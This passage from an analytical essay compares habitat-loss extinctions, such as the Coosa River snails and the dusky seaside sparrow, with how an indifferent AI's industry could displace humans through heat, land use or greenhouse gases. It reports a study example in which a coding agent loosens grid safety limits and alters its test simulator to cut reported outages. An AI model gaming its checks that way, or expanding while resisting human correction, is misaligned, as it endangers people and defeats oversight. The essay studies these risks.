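The model treats every patch as the same size and equally easy to reach, but real patches vary in size and distance, and both affect survival. These differences make the exact threshold unreliable, but they matter less to the general result that a species may need much more habitat than it occupies at any one time.

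### Extinction debt

The model also shows how long extinction can take. Suppose c is 0.1 a year, e is 0.03 a year, and people destroy 80 per cent of the patches at random and then stop. The species is now past the threshold, but an observer might think it was doing well, because it still lives in 70 per cent of the remaining patches, or 14 per cent of the original ones. According to the equation, it takes about 186 years to fall to 1 per cent of the original patches.

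Sean Nee and Robert May extended the model to two competing species in 1992. One always wins when both reach the same patch, while the other survives by reaching empty patches faster. Destroying habitat hurts the stronger competitor more because it colonises more slowly. The weaker one can become more common for a time as its rival declines.

David Tilman, May and two colleagues applied the same idea to many species in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (1994). In their model the best competitor dies out first, even if it was the most abundant species in the surviving patches, and the others follow in order of competitive strength. Tilman and colleagues called these extinctions a debt because they come generations after the clearing that caused them.

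The order in which species disappear depends on the assumption that strong competitors spread slowly, but the delay between habitat loss and extinction does not. *Extinction Debt in Source-Sink Metacommunities* (Mouquet, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2011) also found an extinction debt using a different model, in which immigrants from good habitat keep populations going in poor habitat.

The debt is hard to measure in nature. Some biologists inferred it from the gap between predicted extinctions, based on the species-area formula, and recorded ones, but if He and Hubbell are right, part of that gap is an error in the prediction. Animals that survive without breeding are better evidence. In a survey of molluscs in the southeastern United States, Neves, Bogan and colleagues (1997) report that at least 91 mussel species lived in the main Tennessee River before European settlement. After a century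 of dams and pollution, 49 remained, and 21 of those were probably no longer reproducing. Some mussels live for more than 100 years, so a population can outlast its last successful breeding season by decades.

### The Coosa River snails

The Coosa flows 267 miles from Rome, Georgia, into central Alabama. It used to run over rocky shoals, where the water was shallow, fast and full of oxygen, and snails grazed on plants that grew on the rocks. Between 1914 and 1966, engineers built six major dams on it, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tulotoma Snail*. The river was developed for navigation, flood control and hydroelectric power, according to *American Rivers v. FERC*, a federal appeals court ruling (Millett and Sentelle, 2018).

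The water behind the dams became deep, cold and often short of oxygen, and silt buried the rocks. Biologists had recorded about 82 snail species in the Coosa and its tributaries. Neves and colleagues reported in their survey that recent searches had found only 30 of them. They presumed 26 extinct. The other 26 or so had not been found either, but were not presumed extinct.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Alabama Snail Returns From the Dead* gives a higher figure of 34 species lost between 1914 and 1964, half the river's total. That implies a total of 68, so the two counts use different lists. Even 26 now looks slightly high, because the interrupted rocksnail, a Coosa species on the 1997 list of the extinct, is alive. *Rediscovery of Leptoxis compacta (Anthony, 1854)* (Whelan, Johnson and Harris, 2012) mentions that Alabama's conservation department has bred it in captivity.

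The Mobile River basin, which includes the Coosa, lost an estimated 37 snail and 10 mussel species. These 47 species account for a third of all known freshwater mollusc extinctions worldwide, according to *Conservation Genetics of a Critically Endangered Limpet Genus* (Ó Foighil, Li and colleagues, 2011).

Pollution and silt from farms and logging also harmed these rivers, so the dams may not have caused all the extinctions. The nearby Cahaba River is a rough comparison, since it also took in mine drainage, sewage and silt but has far fewer dams. Biologists presumed 4 of its 36 snail species extinct, or 11 per cent, compared with 32 per cent in the Coosa. The two rivers differ in other ways, and the Coosa had more snails that lived nowhere else, but such a large gap suggests that damming caused much of the loss.

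The slitshells (genus *Gyrotoma*) are the clearest case. They lived only on the shoals of the main Coosa, and reservoirs have covered nearly all of that habitat since the 1960s, according to Outdoor Alabama, the state conservation department's website. Collectors took the last live specimens as water backing up from Logan Martin Dam rose over the rocks.

The slitshells are gone, but how many species were lost is less certain. Biologists recognised six, but after comparing shell shapes, Minton concluded in *Morphometrics Suggest Reduced Diversity in the Freshwater Snail Genus Gyrotoma Shuttleworth, 1845* (2021) that there were probably significantly fewer. Dillon (2018) points out that a 1924 study had already traced different slitshells to different species of a neighbouring genus, which casts doubt on how separate a group they were.

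The slitshells fit Hawking's anthill example even better than the Xerces blue does, because a hydroelectric project flooded them. Unlike Hawking's ants, which presumably had relatives on dry ground, the slitshells lived only on the river bed that the engineers needed to flood.

Snail species that had habitat elsewhere did better. The tulotoma, a large snail that biologists had presumed extinct, turned up in 1988 and 1989 below Jordan Dam and in four tributaries. *On the identity of Leptoxis taeniata* reports that the painted rocksnail survives in four separate populations. It has therefore escaped the flooding but now faces the risks of fragmentation.

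The Endangered Species Act became law in 1973, after the dams were built. In 2013 federal regulators renewed the dams' licence for 30 years, although the US Fish and Wildlife Service had predicted that this could harm every tulotoma and painted rocksnail in the Logan Martin section. The appeals court threw out the licence in 2018, partly because the agency had failed to account for the damage the dams had already done.

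### The dusky seaside sparrow

The dusky seaside sparrow lived only in the marshes of northern Brevard County, Florida, on Merritt Island and along the St Johns River. Ornithologists reclassified it as a subspecies in 1973, so its loss was not strictly the extinction of a species. It is still a useful case because Sykes counted the Merritt Island birds year by year as they disappeared (*Decline and disappearance of the Dusky Seaside Sparrow from Merritt Island, Florida*, 1980).

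The birds nested in salt marsh that flooded only now and then, and the mosquitoes that plagued nearby towns bred there too. From 1946 the local mosquito control district sprayed the marsh with DDT, and later with other insecticides as the mosquitoes became resistant. It then tried flooding the marsh, because salt-marsh mosquitoes lay their eggs on damp ground and standing water stops them breeding. Between 1959 and 1962 the district enclosed almost all of the sparrows' habitat on the island behind permanent dikes.

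| Year | Sparrows on Merritt Island | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1946 | Perhaps 2,000 pairs | Marsh largely intact |
| 1957 | About 600 pairs | Eleven years of spraying |
| 1961–63 | About 70 pairs | Dikes completed, marsh flooding |
| 1968 | 33–34 males | Marsh plants dying |
| 1969 | 30 singing males | Managers begin lowering water |
| 1970 | 18 singing males | Plants slowly recovering |
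| 1973 | 2 males | Restoration continues |
| 1977 | Last 2 males seen | |

The early figures are rough. The figure of 2,000 pairs is based on the assumption that sparrows filled all the suitable marsh as densely as they filled parts of the St Johns marshes in 1968. Donald Nicholson, a local naturalist, estimated that at least 70 per cent of the birds had gone by 1957, and the figure of 600 comes from applying his estimate to the 2,000 pairs. Nicholson blamed the spraying. If he was right, insecticides did most of the early damage, and habitat loss explains less of the decline than short accounts suggest.

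Flooding then destroyed the marsh where the survivors might have recovered. Important nesting plants died within one to three years, and many enclosures turned into open ponds. In two enclosures, the sparrows fell from 35 pairs to two pairs during one study in the early 1960s. Sykes estimated that flooding eliminated about 91 per cent of the island's sparrow habitat.

The dikes did further harm that nobody had planned. Shrubs grew along them and spread into the marsh, and sparrows avoid bushy marsh. Red-winged blackbirds nested in the shrubs and chased male sparrows off their singing perches. The dikes may also have given snakes, rodents and raccoons a way in.

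The federal government declared the bird endangered in 1966, and its last habitat on the island was inside a national wildlife refuge. When managers lowered the water in 1969, the plants came back but the sparrows did not. Sykes thought a small population might have survived if as much good marsh had been available a few years earlier. The birds still alive in the early 1970s were in effect an extinction debt, meaning that earlier habitat loss had already committed them to dying out.

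Along the St Johns, drainage, housing and highway building destroyed the other marshes. Observers found 13 singing males there in 1979. By July 1980 only four were left in the wild and two in captivity, and a thorough search found no females. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which dates the count of six males to 1979, attributes the last step to extinction to chance in a tiny population. Females may also have been dying faster, since six birds would all be male only one time in 64 if the sexes were equally common. The last known dusky sparrow died at Walt Disney World in June 1987, although mosquitoes were the only animals anyone had set out to eliminate.

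### Which species are most vulnerable

A species with a small range is in danger because a single project can cover all of it. The slitshells and the sparrow both had small ranges, and so do some species that biologists once thought were extinct. Whelan and colleagues rediscovered one such snail in 2011 at a single site on the Cahaba River, where one pollution spill could wipe it out.

Animals with a narrow diet or some other special need can starve or stop breeding in a landscape that looks healthy. Mussels are an extreme example. Their larvae must attach to the gills or fins of a fish, usually of particular species, so a dam that drives away the fish can wipe out the mussels without directly harming any adult mussel. In the late 1990s biologists knew the host fish for fewer than 20 per cent of the mussels in the southeastern United States.

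Slow breeding makes losses hard to replace. Large animals generally breed slowly, and Johnson reports in *Past and future decline and extinction of species* that 59 per cent of the largest living vertebrates are threatened, about twice the share among all assessed species. Hunting accounts for part of that difference. *Multiscale Threats Shape the Occurrence Dynamics of a Threatened Aquatic Salamander* lists long life and long generations among the traits of species that carry extinction debts, because the numbers of a species that lives long and breeds slowly, as humans do, can look healthy for years after it has stopped replacing itself.

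Species that cannot move cannot escape when their habitat is destroyed, nor can they resettle patches where their neighbours have died out. In the Levins model they have a low colonisation rate, c, so they reach the extinction threshold while more of their habitat remains. Snails on a shoal are an obvious example. Mobile species also need suitable habitat to move to. The dusky sparrow could fly, and observers once found one 32 kilometres from the nearest known breeding site, but it still needed a salt marsh to settle in.

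## Whether displacement requires rivalry

People who argue about AI often ask whether it would be a rival to humans, but the engineers who dammed the Coosa were not rivals of its snails in any ordinary sense. "Rival" can mean three things here, and each can apply without the others.

Hostile intent means wanting the other side to come to harm. Competition for a shared resource means whatever one side uses is unavailable to the other. Strategic opposition means each side anticipates the other's moves and tries to defeat its plans. Chess players oppose each other strategically, usually without hostility. Two trees side by side compete for light without intending or planning anything.

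Extinction does not require hostile intent. Even Tasmania's bounty on thylacines, one of the likeliest cases of hostility, was meant to protect sheep. Extinction does not require strategic opposition either, because species that cannot plan, such as snails, can still be wiped out. Opposition can give the stronger side an extra reason to kill, which matters more when the weaker side can plan, as humans can.

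Competition is harder to rule out, since the engineers and the snails did both use the same river bed.

### How ecologists classify harm between species

Ecologists classify interactions by their effect on each side's survival and reproduction. Competition harms both sides because they need some of the same resources. Macmillan's biology textbook chapter *Interactions between Species May Increase, Decrease, or Have No Effect on Fitness* adds that sharing a resource does harm only when it is scarce. Lions and hyenas compete for wildebeest but not for air, because there is enough air for both.

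Macmillan's *Species Interactions Vary in Direction and Strength across a Continuum*, another textbook chapter, describes two main forms of competition. In interference competition, one species keeps another away from a resource. Blackbirds did this when they chased dusky seaside sparrows off their singing perches. In exploitation competition, both species can reach the resource, but one leaves less of it for the other, as when grasshoppers and aphids feed on the same plant. An AI that fenced off farmland would be competing with people by interference, and one that pumped a river dry upstream of them would be competing by exploitation.

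In amensalism, one side is harmed and the other is unaffected. The first textbook's example is a herd of bison or elephants that crushes insects and plants as it walks. The textbook describes such interactions as "more accidental in nature" than the other types. Amensalism can also be the extreme case of lopsided competition, in which both sides use the same resource but only one is harmed.

The Coosa dams fit this extreme case. The snails and the engineers both needed the shoals, but the snails did not reduce the amount of electricity the dams produced. The Xerces blue likewise did not hinder the builders of San Francisco. So extinction through habitat loss requires the two sides to need some of the same things, but it can happen without the victim posing any competition to the other side.

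### When the harmed species dies out

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed the standard equations for competition in the 1920s. For the harmed species, which I will call the natives only as a label for species 1, the equation is

dN1/dt = r1N1(1 − (N1 + a12N2)/K1).

Here N1 is the number of natives, and N2 is the number of newcomers that harm them. K1 is the number of natives the habitat can support without newcomers, and r1 is how fast natives multiply when there are few of them. The coefficient a12 measures overlap as the share of what one native needs to live that each newcomer takes away.

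A matching equation describes the newcomers, with a coefficient a21 for the harm the natives do to them. In amensalism a21 is zero, so the newcomers grow to K2, the most their own habitat can support, and stay there. The natives then settle where their growth is zero, at

N1 = K1 − a12K2.

If a12K2 is at least K1, this leaves no natives, and they decline until they die out.

Suppose K1 is 1,000, K2 is 3,000 and a12 is 0.5. The newcomers take up room for 0.5 × 3,000 = 1,500 natives. There was only room for 1,000, so the natives disappear, even though each newcomer takes only half the room a native needs. If the newcomers had levelled off at 1,200, they would have taken up room for 600 natives, and 400 natives would have survived.

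The decline can be slow. If r1 is 0.1 a year and the newcomers are already at full strength, the natives take about 116 years to fall from 1,000 to one.

Rivalry can protect the natives, and natives that do the newcomers no harm lack this protection. Suppose the natives did harm the newcomers, with a21 equal to 4. A full population of 1,000 natives would then take up room for 4,000 newcomers, more than the 3,000 the habitat could support, so a few new arrivals could never get established.

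N2 could count reservoirs, city blocks or solar farms instead of animals, with K2 as the point where building more stops being worthwhile. The equation is crude because it treats the whole habitat as one well-mixed place, whereas real species often survive in parts of it that the newcomers do not reach.

### Introduced predators and introduced competitors

The equation shows that a competitor can end a species, but introduced competitors have rarely done so. The best figures are for birds. Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues (2012), in *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions at the Species and Subspecies*, reviewed 279 kinds of bird lost since 1500, about half of them species and half subspecies. Introduced species contributed to 152 of the losses, in these ways:

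| How introduced species harmed the birds | Kinds of bird lost |
|---|---|
| Predation | 117 |
| Habitat degradation | 31 |
| Disease | 29 |
| Competition | 6 |

The numbers add up to more than 152 because some birds were harmed in more than one way. Rats and cats were the worst predators. On Guam, the brown tree snake wiped out one species and three subspecies.

Szabo and colleagues had to infer the cause of many older losses from what was harming other birds in the same place. Competition is also harder to detect than predation, because starvation leaves less evidence than an attack on a nest. The true figure for competition may well be higher than six, but it would have to be about twenty times that to match predation.

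Other groups show the same pattern. Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues (2020), in *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, conclude that introduced predators are "far more likely" than introduced competitors to cause extinctions. About 14,000 plant species now grow wild outside their native ranges, yet there is no documented case of invading plants alone driving another plant extinct. They blame the rosy wolfsnail for the loss of at least 134 snail species and the Nile perch for the loss of 200 fish species in Lake Victoria. The only clear competitors among their examples of destructive invaders are the zebra and quagga mussels, which eliminated several dozen native mussel species from parts of North America but not worldwide.

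The evidence that predators cause extinctions is weaker in some places than in others. *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, which covers Australia's mammals, criticises an analysis that found introduced predators more dangerous than native ones. The review objects that this result depended largely on four poison-baiting studies that had no data on predator numbers. It still considers it suggestive that most of the lost mammals were the size that foxes and cats hunt. This dispute does not affect the bird figures.

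One explanation for why competition rarely causes extinction is that strong competitors spread slowly and so leave room for weaker ones, as in Tilman's extinction-debt model. The fossil record supports this, since earlier mass migrations between continents caused few if any extinctions through competition.

Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, argue that human help can free introduced species from the usual tradeoffs. Gardeners and farmers keep replanting some species, so the supply of seed does not depend on how well the plants spread by themselves. Many introduced plants have also left their diseases behind. On average, 473 European species growing wild in the United States have 84 per cent fewer fungi infecting them than they do at home.

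Catford and colleagues simulated 20 species that could coexist indefinitely, then gave the tenth-best competitor a steady supply of outside colonists. At the lowest of three supply rates, three of the ten weaker species eventually died out. Doubling the rate raised the losses to five, and doubling it again raised them to seven. The nine stronger species were unaffected. The losses came slowly, as an extinction debt, so some competitive extinctions may not have happened yet. But the better competitor always wins in this model, and Catford and colleagues note that most introduced species never become dominant.

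"A competing species" is therefore a poor description of the danger from AI. Taken literally, it suggests slow losses and many survivors. Predators have a much worse record than competitors, but that record does not carry over to an indifferent AI either, because a predator seeks out its victims and gains by eating them. An AI would resemble a predator only if it wanted people's bodies for something, as in Yudkowsky's line that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else.

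The 31 birds lost partly through habitat degradation are a better match for harm from indifferent AI. Goats on Guadalupe Island and sheep on Mangere Island ate the vegetation that birds lived in. In Hawaii, pigs rooting for food changed the forest in ways that let introduced mosquitoes carrying bird malaria spread. None of these animals was hunting birds, yet habitat degradation contributed to five times as many losses as competition did.

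An AI's industry might also escape the trade-offs that usually protect weaker competitors. Factories could keep supplying machines to a place even if the machines did badly there, much as gardens supply seed. This is a reason to take little comfort from the fossil record, but the argument is an untested analogy.

### Optimisers that neglect a variable

Computer scientists have reached a similar conclusion without drawing on biology. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, considers a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can change. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad for them. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

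For example, suppose an AI controls 100 hectares and aims to have as much land as possible for computing. People want both computing and food, and their benefit is the product of the land areas used for each.

| Hectares for computing | Hectares for food | Benefit to people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 95 | 5 | 475 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The AI starts at the top of the table and works down. At first people are better off, so they have no obvious reason to object. But the AI's objective doesn't include food, so every hectare of farmland is worth more to it as computing space, and it keeps converting farmland until none is left.

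*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a general version. In its model, people care about several features of the world and always want more of each. A shared limit constrains all the features, so having more of one eventually means having less of another. People give a robot an objective that covers only some of the features, and the robot maximizes that objective.

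Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a fixed state, every feature missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If a missing feature were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature in the objective, so the world would not yet have settled.

This need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible level may be tolerable. If a law reserved 30 hectares for food in the example, the AI would stop at 70 for computing, and people would get 2,100, more than they started with. The second theorem gives a condition under which disaster is certain. For any level of harm, if a feature missing from the objective can fall far enough, the AI will eventually leave people at least that badly off, whatever method it uses to pursue the objective.

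That theorem also requires, roughly, that any sufficiently extreme change to the world be either impossible or bad for people. This holds if, for instance, each extra unit of a good thing matters less than the last, relative to what people give up for it. Without this condition, pursuing some incomplete objectives would do people no lasting harm.

The robot in this proof has no ill will and never tries to outwit anyone. It does not even need to know that people exist. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how the result fails when the assumptions change:

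- If the robot leaves every missing feature as it found it, any gain on its objective is a real gain for people. The difficulty is protecting a long list of things that nobody has written down.
- If people can regularly change the objective or switch the robot off, they can keep steering it towards whatever they currently value most. This reliably helps them if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often they check, and does not interfere with their control.
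- If the robot does both, the process ends in the best state that people could have reached.

The result also depends on food and computing competing for the same limited land. If food grew on land that was useless for computing, the AI would gain nothing by taking it. An AI that stopped once it had enough computing might also leave plenty of food. The theorem therefore shows what follows from complete neglect and unlimited optimisation, but leaves open whether real AI systems would show either.

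In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much people would have to tell an AI to be safe from this. They study an AI with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In one example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping the number of outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator meant to test its work. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a huge blackout rises.

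Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information, in bits, that the objective must contain about what people want if the AI is to stay above a chosen safety threshold V:

information ≥ (1/p) × [V log2(V/q) + (1 − V) log2((1 − V)/(1 − q))].

Here q is roughly how well people would fare if a very capable AI pursued a random objective, and p is the highest chance that such an AI could bring about any particular outcome. The factor 1/p appears because any single safe outcome described to the AI will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the AI needs a long list of alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the coding agent might need millions or billions of them, at perhaps terabytes each.

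If V is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the formula gives a requirement of about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is far less than developers already use in training. But the requirement grows in proportion to 1/p, so if p were one in a million billion, it would be about 500 terabytes. Changing q matters much less, since making it a thousand times smaller slightly more than doubles the requirement. The result therefore depends mainly on how unlikely it is that even a very capable AI could bring about any one outcome described to it in advance. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, so an AI that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about another. A second version lets the AI generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. People's preferences are surely more regular than either version assumes.

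In this model an incompetent AI is harmless. An untrained robot falls over, but a superintelligent one with a random objective might rearrange the world. Marklund and colleagues also prove that if designers keep the AI's behaviour close enough to a harmless starting point, even a little information about people's wishes can make the AI better than no AI. Limiting capability can therefore also avoid the bad result, as long as the limit holds.

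### Overlap, scale and restraint

Displacement does not require hostility or strategic opposition in either the biology or the mathematics. But using resources is not enough to cause it. People have farmed, mined and built across much of the world, and most of the species around them are still alive. Three further conditions have to hold, and each has a counterpart in the competition equation.

The first condition is overlap, which a12 measures. The expanding party must take something its victim needs to survive. The slitshells lived only on the shoals that the dams flooded, while the tulotoma survived because it also lived in tributaries. For humans, the resources that matter most are farmland, fresh water and a tolerable climate. Solar panels in an empty desert would take little that people need, unless there were enough of them to change the climate elsewhere.

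Scale matters because even complete overlap leaves survivors if the expansion is small. In the worked example, the newcomers had to reach 2,000 before the natives died out. The amount of industry that would drive humans extinct depends on physics and engineering.

The last condition is that nothing stops the expansion in time. If the newcomers had stopped at 1,600 when they could have reached 3,000, then 200 natives would have survived. The restraint may come from the expanding party's own goals, rules that others enforce, or the victim's resistance. Szabo and colleagues report that conservation prevented at least 31 bird extinctions over the last century. The birds survived through no effort of their own, because some people valued their survival and had enough influence over the rest. An indifferent AI would by definition have no such motive of its own.

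## How much industry would make Earth unlivable for humans

Simple physics gives a rough estimate of how large an industry would have to be to threaten human survival. An industry that released about 600 times as much heat as people's energy use does today would warm the Earth by 6 or 7 °C. An industry that ran on solar panels could take up all the world's cropland if it used about 30 times as much energy as people use today. Data centres, the buildings where AI systems run, now account for about 0.3 per cent of people's energy use.

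### How humans compare with vulnerable species

Humans share few of the traits that doomed the slitshells and the dusky seaside sparrow. People live on every continent, eat almost anything, and build shelter where the climate would otherwise kill them. They do breed slowly, but there are about eight billion of them.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how he and two colleagues looked for ways an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. They started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for any of these to work. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But survivors scattered among small refuges would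 face the bad luck and inbreeding that drive other small populations extinct.

Humans are most vulnerable through their food supply. Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015), in *Human domination of the biosphere*, point out that everything people eat comes from living plants and animals. People have transformed about 83 per cent of the Earth's ice-free land and use more than 56 per cent of the accessible fresh water, mostly to irrigate crops. Producing and supplying food takes 15 to 30 per cent of the world's energy. Crops also need phosphorus, which has no substitute.

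Humans can live in many habitats and eat many foods, but nearly all of them now depend on farmland. Before farming, Earth supported only a few million people. If farming failed everywhere, a similar number might survive by hunting and gathering, provided enough wild land remained.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules (billion billion joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 655 exajoules, as reported in Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). Averaged over a year, these totals are 19 and 21 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts). Spread over the Earth's surface, 20 TW is 0.04 watts per square metre.

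Sunlight supplies far more energy than people use. It delivers 1,360 watts per square metre at the Earth's distance from the Sun, which averages 340 over the whole globe. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent and absorbs the remaining 238. Adding 10 per cent to the absorbed energy would take about 12,000 TW, or roughly 600 times today's human energy use.

A warmer planet radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature measured from absolute zero. The Earth therefore warms until it radiates the extra heat away. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the formula

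ΔT = T × ((1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1),

where ΔT is the warming, T the starting temperature, Q the added heat and F the absorbed sunlight. With Q/F at 0.1 and T at 288 kelvins (15 °C, the average at the surface), the warming is about 7 °C. Using 255 kelvins instead, the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates to space, gives about 6 °C.

Both figures leave out feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The real warming would probably be larger than the formula predicts.

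Balbi and Lingam take three danger levels from earlier research. The table applies their formula to each, starting from 20 TW.

| Warming | Possible effect | Energy use compared with today | Time at 3% growth a year | Time if output doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 520 times | 212 years | 9 years |
| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 1,080 times | 236 years | 10 years |
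| 42 °C | Earth begins to lose its water to space | 4,400 times | 284 years | 12 years |

Heat alone would probably cause human extinction somewhere between the last two rows. With 12 °C of warming, people could still live near the poles if they could grow food there. With 42 °C of warming, the average surface temperature would be 57 °C. The last row requires four times as much energy as the one above it, but if energy use doubled every year, it would come only two years later, so the speed of growth matters much more than the exact danger level.

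Growth of 3 per cent a year is somewhat faster than people have managed. The Energy Institute reports a sixfold rise in energy demand over 75 years, which works out at 2.4 per cent a year. Demand grew by 1.3 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*. At that rate, a 600-fold increase would take about 500 years.

Balbi and Lingam conclude that energy use growing at about 1 per cent a year would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable in less than 1,000 years. They start from around 1800, when people used about a thirtieth as much energy as they do now. Starting from today, the same growth would bring 6 °C of warming in about 630 years, which is consistent with their result given their earlier starting point.

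Fuel may be a tighter limit than heat. Running 12,000 TW for a year takes about 380,000 exajoules. Schramski and colleagues estimate that less than 40,000 exajoules of recoverable fossil fuel remain, enough for about five weeks. They estimate recoverable nuclear fuel at roughly 500,000 exajoules, enough for about 16 months. The oceans take years to warm, so an industry would need a larger energy source to sustain the heating, such as nuclear fusion or sunlight collected in space and beamed down.

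An AI able to collect that much sunlight in space could also use it there. Balbi and Lingam describe moving industry off the planet and shading the Earth as two ways to keep growing without overheating the planet. An AI might choose either one to keep its own machines cool. But machines can work at temperatures that would kill crops, so an AI protecting its equipment would not necessarily limit the heating in time to save people.

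### Land and water

Solar panels on the ground use light that was already reaching Earth, so they add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. For perfectly black panels that turned all the light into useful power, Balbi and Lingam put the added heat at 30 per cent of the power produced. Real panels waste most of the light they absorb, so they add more heat for each unit of electricity, especially on pale desert ground. If black panels covered the whole planet, as in Sutskever's prediction, the formula implies about 27 °C of warming.

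If industry ran on solar power from land, people would run out of land long before energy use reached the 600-fold increase in the waste-heat calculation. Suppose panels receive 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night, and turn a fifth of it into electricity. Supplying today's 20 TW would take 500,000 square kilometres, about the area of Spain. Covering all the world's land would supply about 6,000 TW, or 300 times today's energy use, which is only half the increase in that calculation.

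Farmers could lose their fields much sooner. Crops grow on roughly 15 million square kilometres, about a tenth of the world's land. Solar panels covering that area would supply 30 times today's energy use. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in five years. Cropland would be attractive to build on because it is mostly flat and already cleared. If the AI started with deserts instead, farms might survive until the industry was nearly ten times larger.

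Solar power output rose by about 30 per cent in 2025, according to the Energy Institute, and the IEA puts the increase at 600 terawatt-hours. If growth continued at 30 per cent a year, panels would cover all the world's land in about 38 years. Nobody expects that, because people will eventually have as much electricity as they are willing to pay for, and because they want land for other things, which makes it expensive. An indifferent AI's demand for electricity would have no such limit if more power always helped it achieve its goal, and the price of land would restrain it only while it had to buy land.

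Fresh water could also run short early. Evaporating a cubic kilometre of water carries away about as much heat as a 78-gigawatt industry produces in a year. People withdraw roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres a year from rivers, lakes and wells. An industry using 15 times as much energy as humanity does today would need about the same amount if it cooled itself only by evaporating fresh water. It could use seawater or air instead, so this limit depends on where the AI builds and which cooling method is cheapest.

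### Changes to the atmosphere

Changing the air takes much less industry than heating the planet directly. The greenhouse gases people have added now trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times the heat released by human energy use.

Vermeer's team concluded that AI could not cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people would move, if necessary to the poles. They reached a different conclusion about much more potent greenhouse gases, which factories can make in bulk and which stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave no habitable place on Earth.

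That quantity may be too low. Sulphur hexafluoride, which power companies use to insulate electrical equipment, is one of the most potent of these gases. Its measured strength implies that 300 million tonnes would trap about 7 watts per square metre, less than a third of the 24 in the waste-heat calculation. Making every refuge unlivable might take a billion tonnes or more, which would still be a modest output for an industry many times the size of today's.

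The Scientific American essay adds that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. It lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction, and one is the objective of doing so. If that is right, an indifferent AI could not cause extinction.

The claim is convincing for industry of roughly the present size, because making hundreds of millions of tonnes of a rare gas would be a huge project with no other purpose. It is less convincing for an industry hundreds of times larger, because chip factories use some of these gases and an indifferent AI would have little reason to contain the leaks. Vermeer's team studied how an AI might use three known threats, but did not examine what would happen if industry kept growing.

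In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano also writes that the by-products of rapid industrialisation, such as changes to the climate, are a more important and more plausible danger than a shell of solar collectors around the Sun.

Tegmark gives the example of an AI that removes oxygen from the air to slow corrosion. Oxygen loss is harder to imagine as a by-product. The air holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning all the recoverable fossil fuel would use up only about 0.25 per cent of it, so an AI would have to remove the oxygen on purpose.

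### Blocked sunlight

The shell or swarm of collectors that Soares imagines around the Sun is called a Dyson sphere. If it blocked all sunlight from reaching the Earth, the only heat left would come from inside the planet. Balbi and Lingam estimate the heat from radioactive rock at 0.074 watts per square metre, which would keep the surface at roughly −240 °C, cold enough to freeze the air. Crops would fail within weeks of losing sunlight, long before the planet got that cold.

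A partial swarm would also do harm. If it blocked a tenth of the sunlight, Earth would cool by about 7.5 °C, according to the formula. People survived the last ice age, when the world was perhaps 6 °C colder than before industrialisation, but they lived by hunting and gathering rather than farming.

Such a swarm would intercept a tenth of the Sun's output, which is about two trillion times today's energy use. Reaching that level would take about 41 doublings, compared with nine for the waste-heat calculation and five for the cropland. An industry that grew mainly on the Earth would make the planet unlivable long before it could dim the Sun. Blocked sunlight is therefore mostly a danger from an AI that moves into space early and leaves the Earth's surface largely alone.

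Solar collectors near the Earth could darken it much sooner. To block a tenth of the light that reaches the planet, they would need to intercept about 17,000 TW, about 870 times today's energy use. An AI would lose little by placing them elsewhere or leaving a gap in a larger swarm, but an indifferent AI would have no reason of its own to do so.

### The energy in living things

To support the claim that the biosphere is worth harvesting, Soares writes from memory that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight over a square metre for a day.

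Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimate in *The biomass distribution on Earth* that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, 470 billion of it on land. Schramski and colleagues put the chemical energy in biomass at 35 billion joules per tonne of carbon.

Burning all the life on an average square metre of land would release about 110 million joules. The Earth absorbs about 21 million joules of sunlight per square metre each day, so this is about five days' worth of sunlight. Averaged over the whole planet, including the oceans, which contain little living matter per square metre, it is less than two days' worth.

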